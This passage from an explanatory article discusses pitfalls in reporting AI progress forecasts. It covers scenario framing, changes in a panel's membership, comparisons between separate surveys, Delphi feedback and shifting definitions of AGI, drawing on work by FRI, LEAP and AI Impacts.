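The same instruction can make a scenario's percentage look too high. The average economist in that survey gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance by 2030. The moderate scenario includes automating almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, yet FRI's median expert gave the apparently easier eight-hour target a 50% chance. The two surveys reached different people at different times, but part of the gap may arise because the world only has to be closer to "moderate" than to "slow" to count as moderate.

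The choice of scenarios also matters. A commenter on titotal's post argues that even the slow scenario is ambitious, since it includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and puts the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 well below 0.1%. Panellists who agreed still had to divide 100% among the three scenarios. A fourth option for less progress than "slow" would have shown how many panellists held this view. Writers can also reduce the effect of vividness by giving the probability of the broad outcome before the story and describing every scenario in similar detail.

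### Reporting a change

When a survey's average date moves earlier, the same people may have changed their minds, different people may have answered, or the question may have changed. To separate changes of mind from changes in who answered, the Forecasting Research Institute compared 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. On a ten-level scale of AI's impact by 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

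FRI reports this result under a heading that both groups had updated upward. Among individual participants, however, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. A fairer summary would be that most people moved little, and slightly more made large moves up than down.

A panel's average forecast can change just because its membership changes. Suppose a panel of 100 people has an average date of 2040. If 20 people who average 2050 leave and 20 who average 2030 join, the average moves four years earlier even though nobody has changed their mind. Participation varies in practice. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the second survey of FRI's panel, covers answers from 277 experts, while the full panel had 339.

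Comparing separate surveys is even riskier. In Karger and colleagues' survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 10% chance. When FRI gave a shorter version to its own panel in February, the median economist gave it 20%. The difference may come as much from which economists were surveyed as from the later date, so it doesn't show that economists had doubled their estimate.

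Repeating a question word for word rules out wording as the cause of a change in forecasts. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reused almost all of the 2022 questions. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for it being able to automate every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. But the number of participants also rose from 738 to 2,778. Comparing researchers from the same conferences in both years would better test whether opinions had changed.

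In Delphi studies, experts see one another's anonymous forecasts and then revise their own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a review of 13 such studies about AI. This feedback may bring the experts' forecasts closer together even without new evidence, so a report should include their first forecasts as well as their last.

A chart of forecasts over time needs a visible break wherever a definition changes. In August 2026 the AI Futures forecasters specified that their dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. Some had already assumed this, although the project's documents implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns. FRI's June article defines AGI in the main text as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote refers to outperforming the best humans. If a later survey uses only one of these definitions,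 FRI will need to confirm which one its panellists saw in 2026 before anyone can compare the two surveys' dates.
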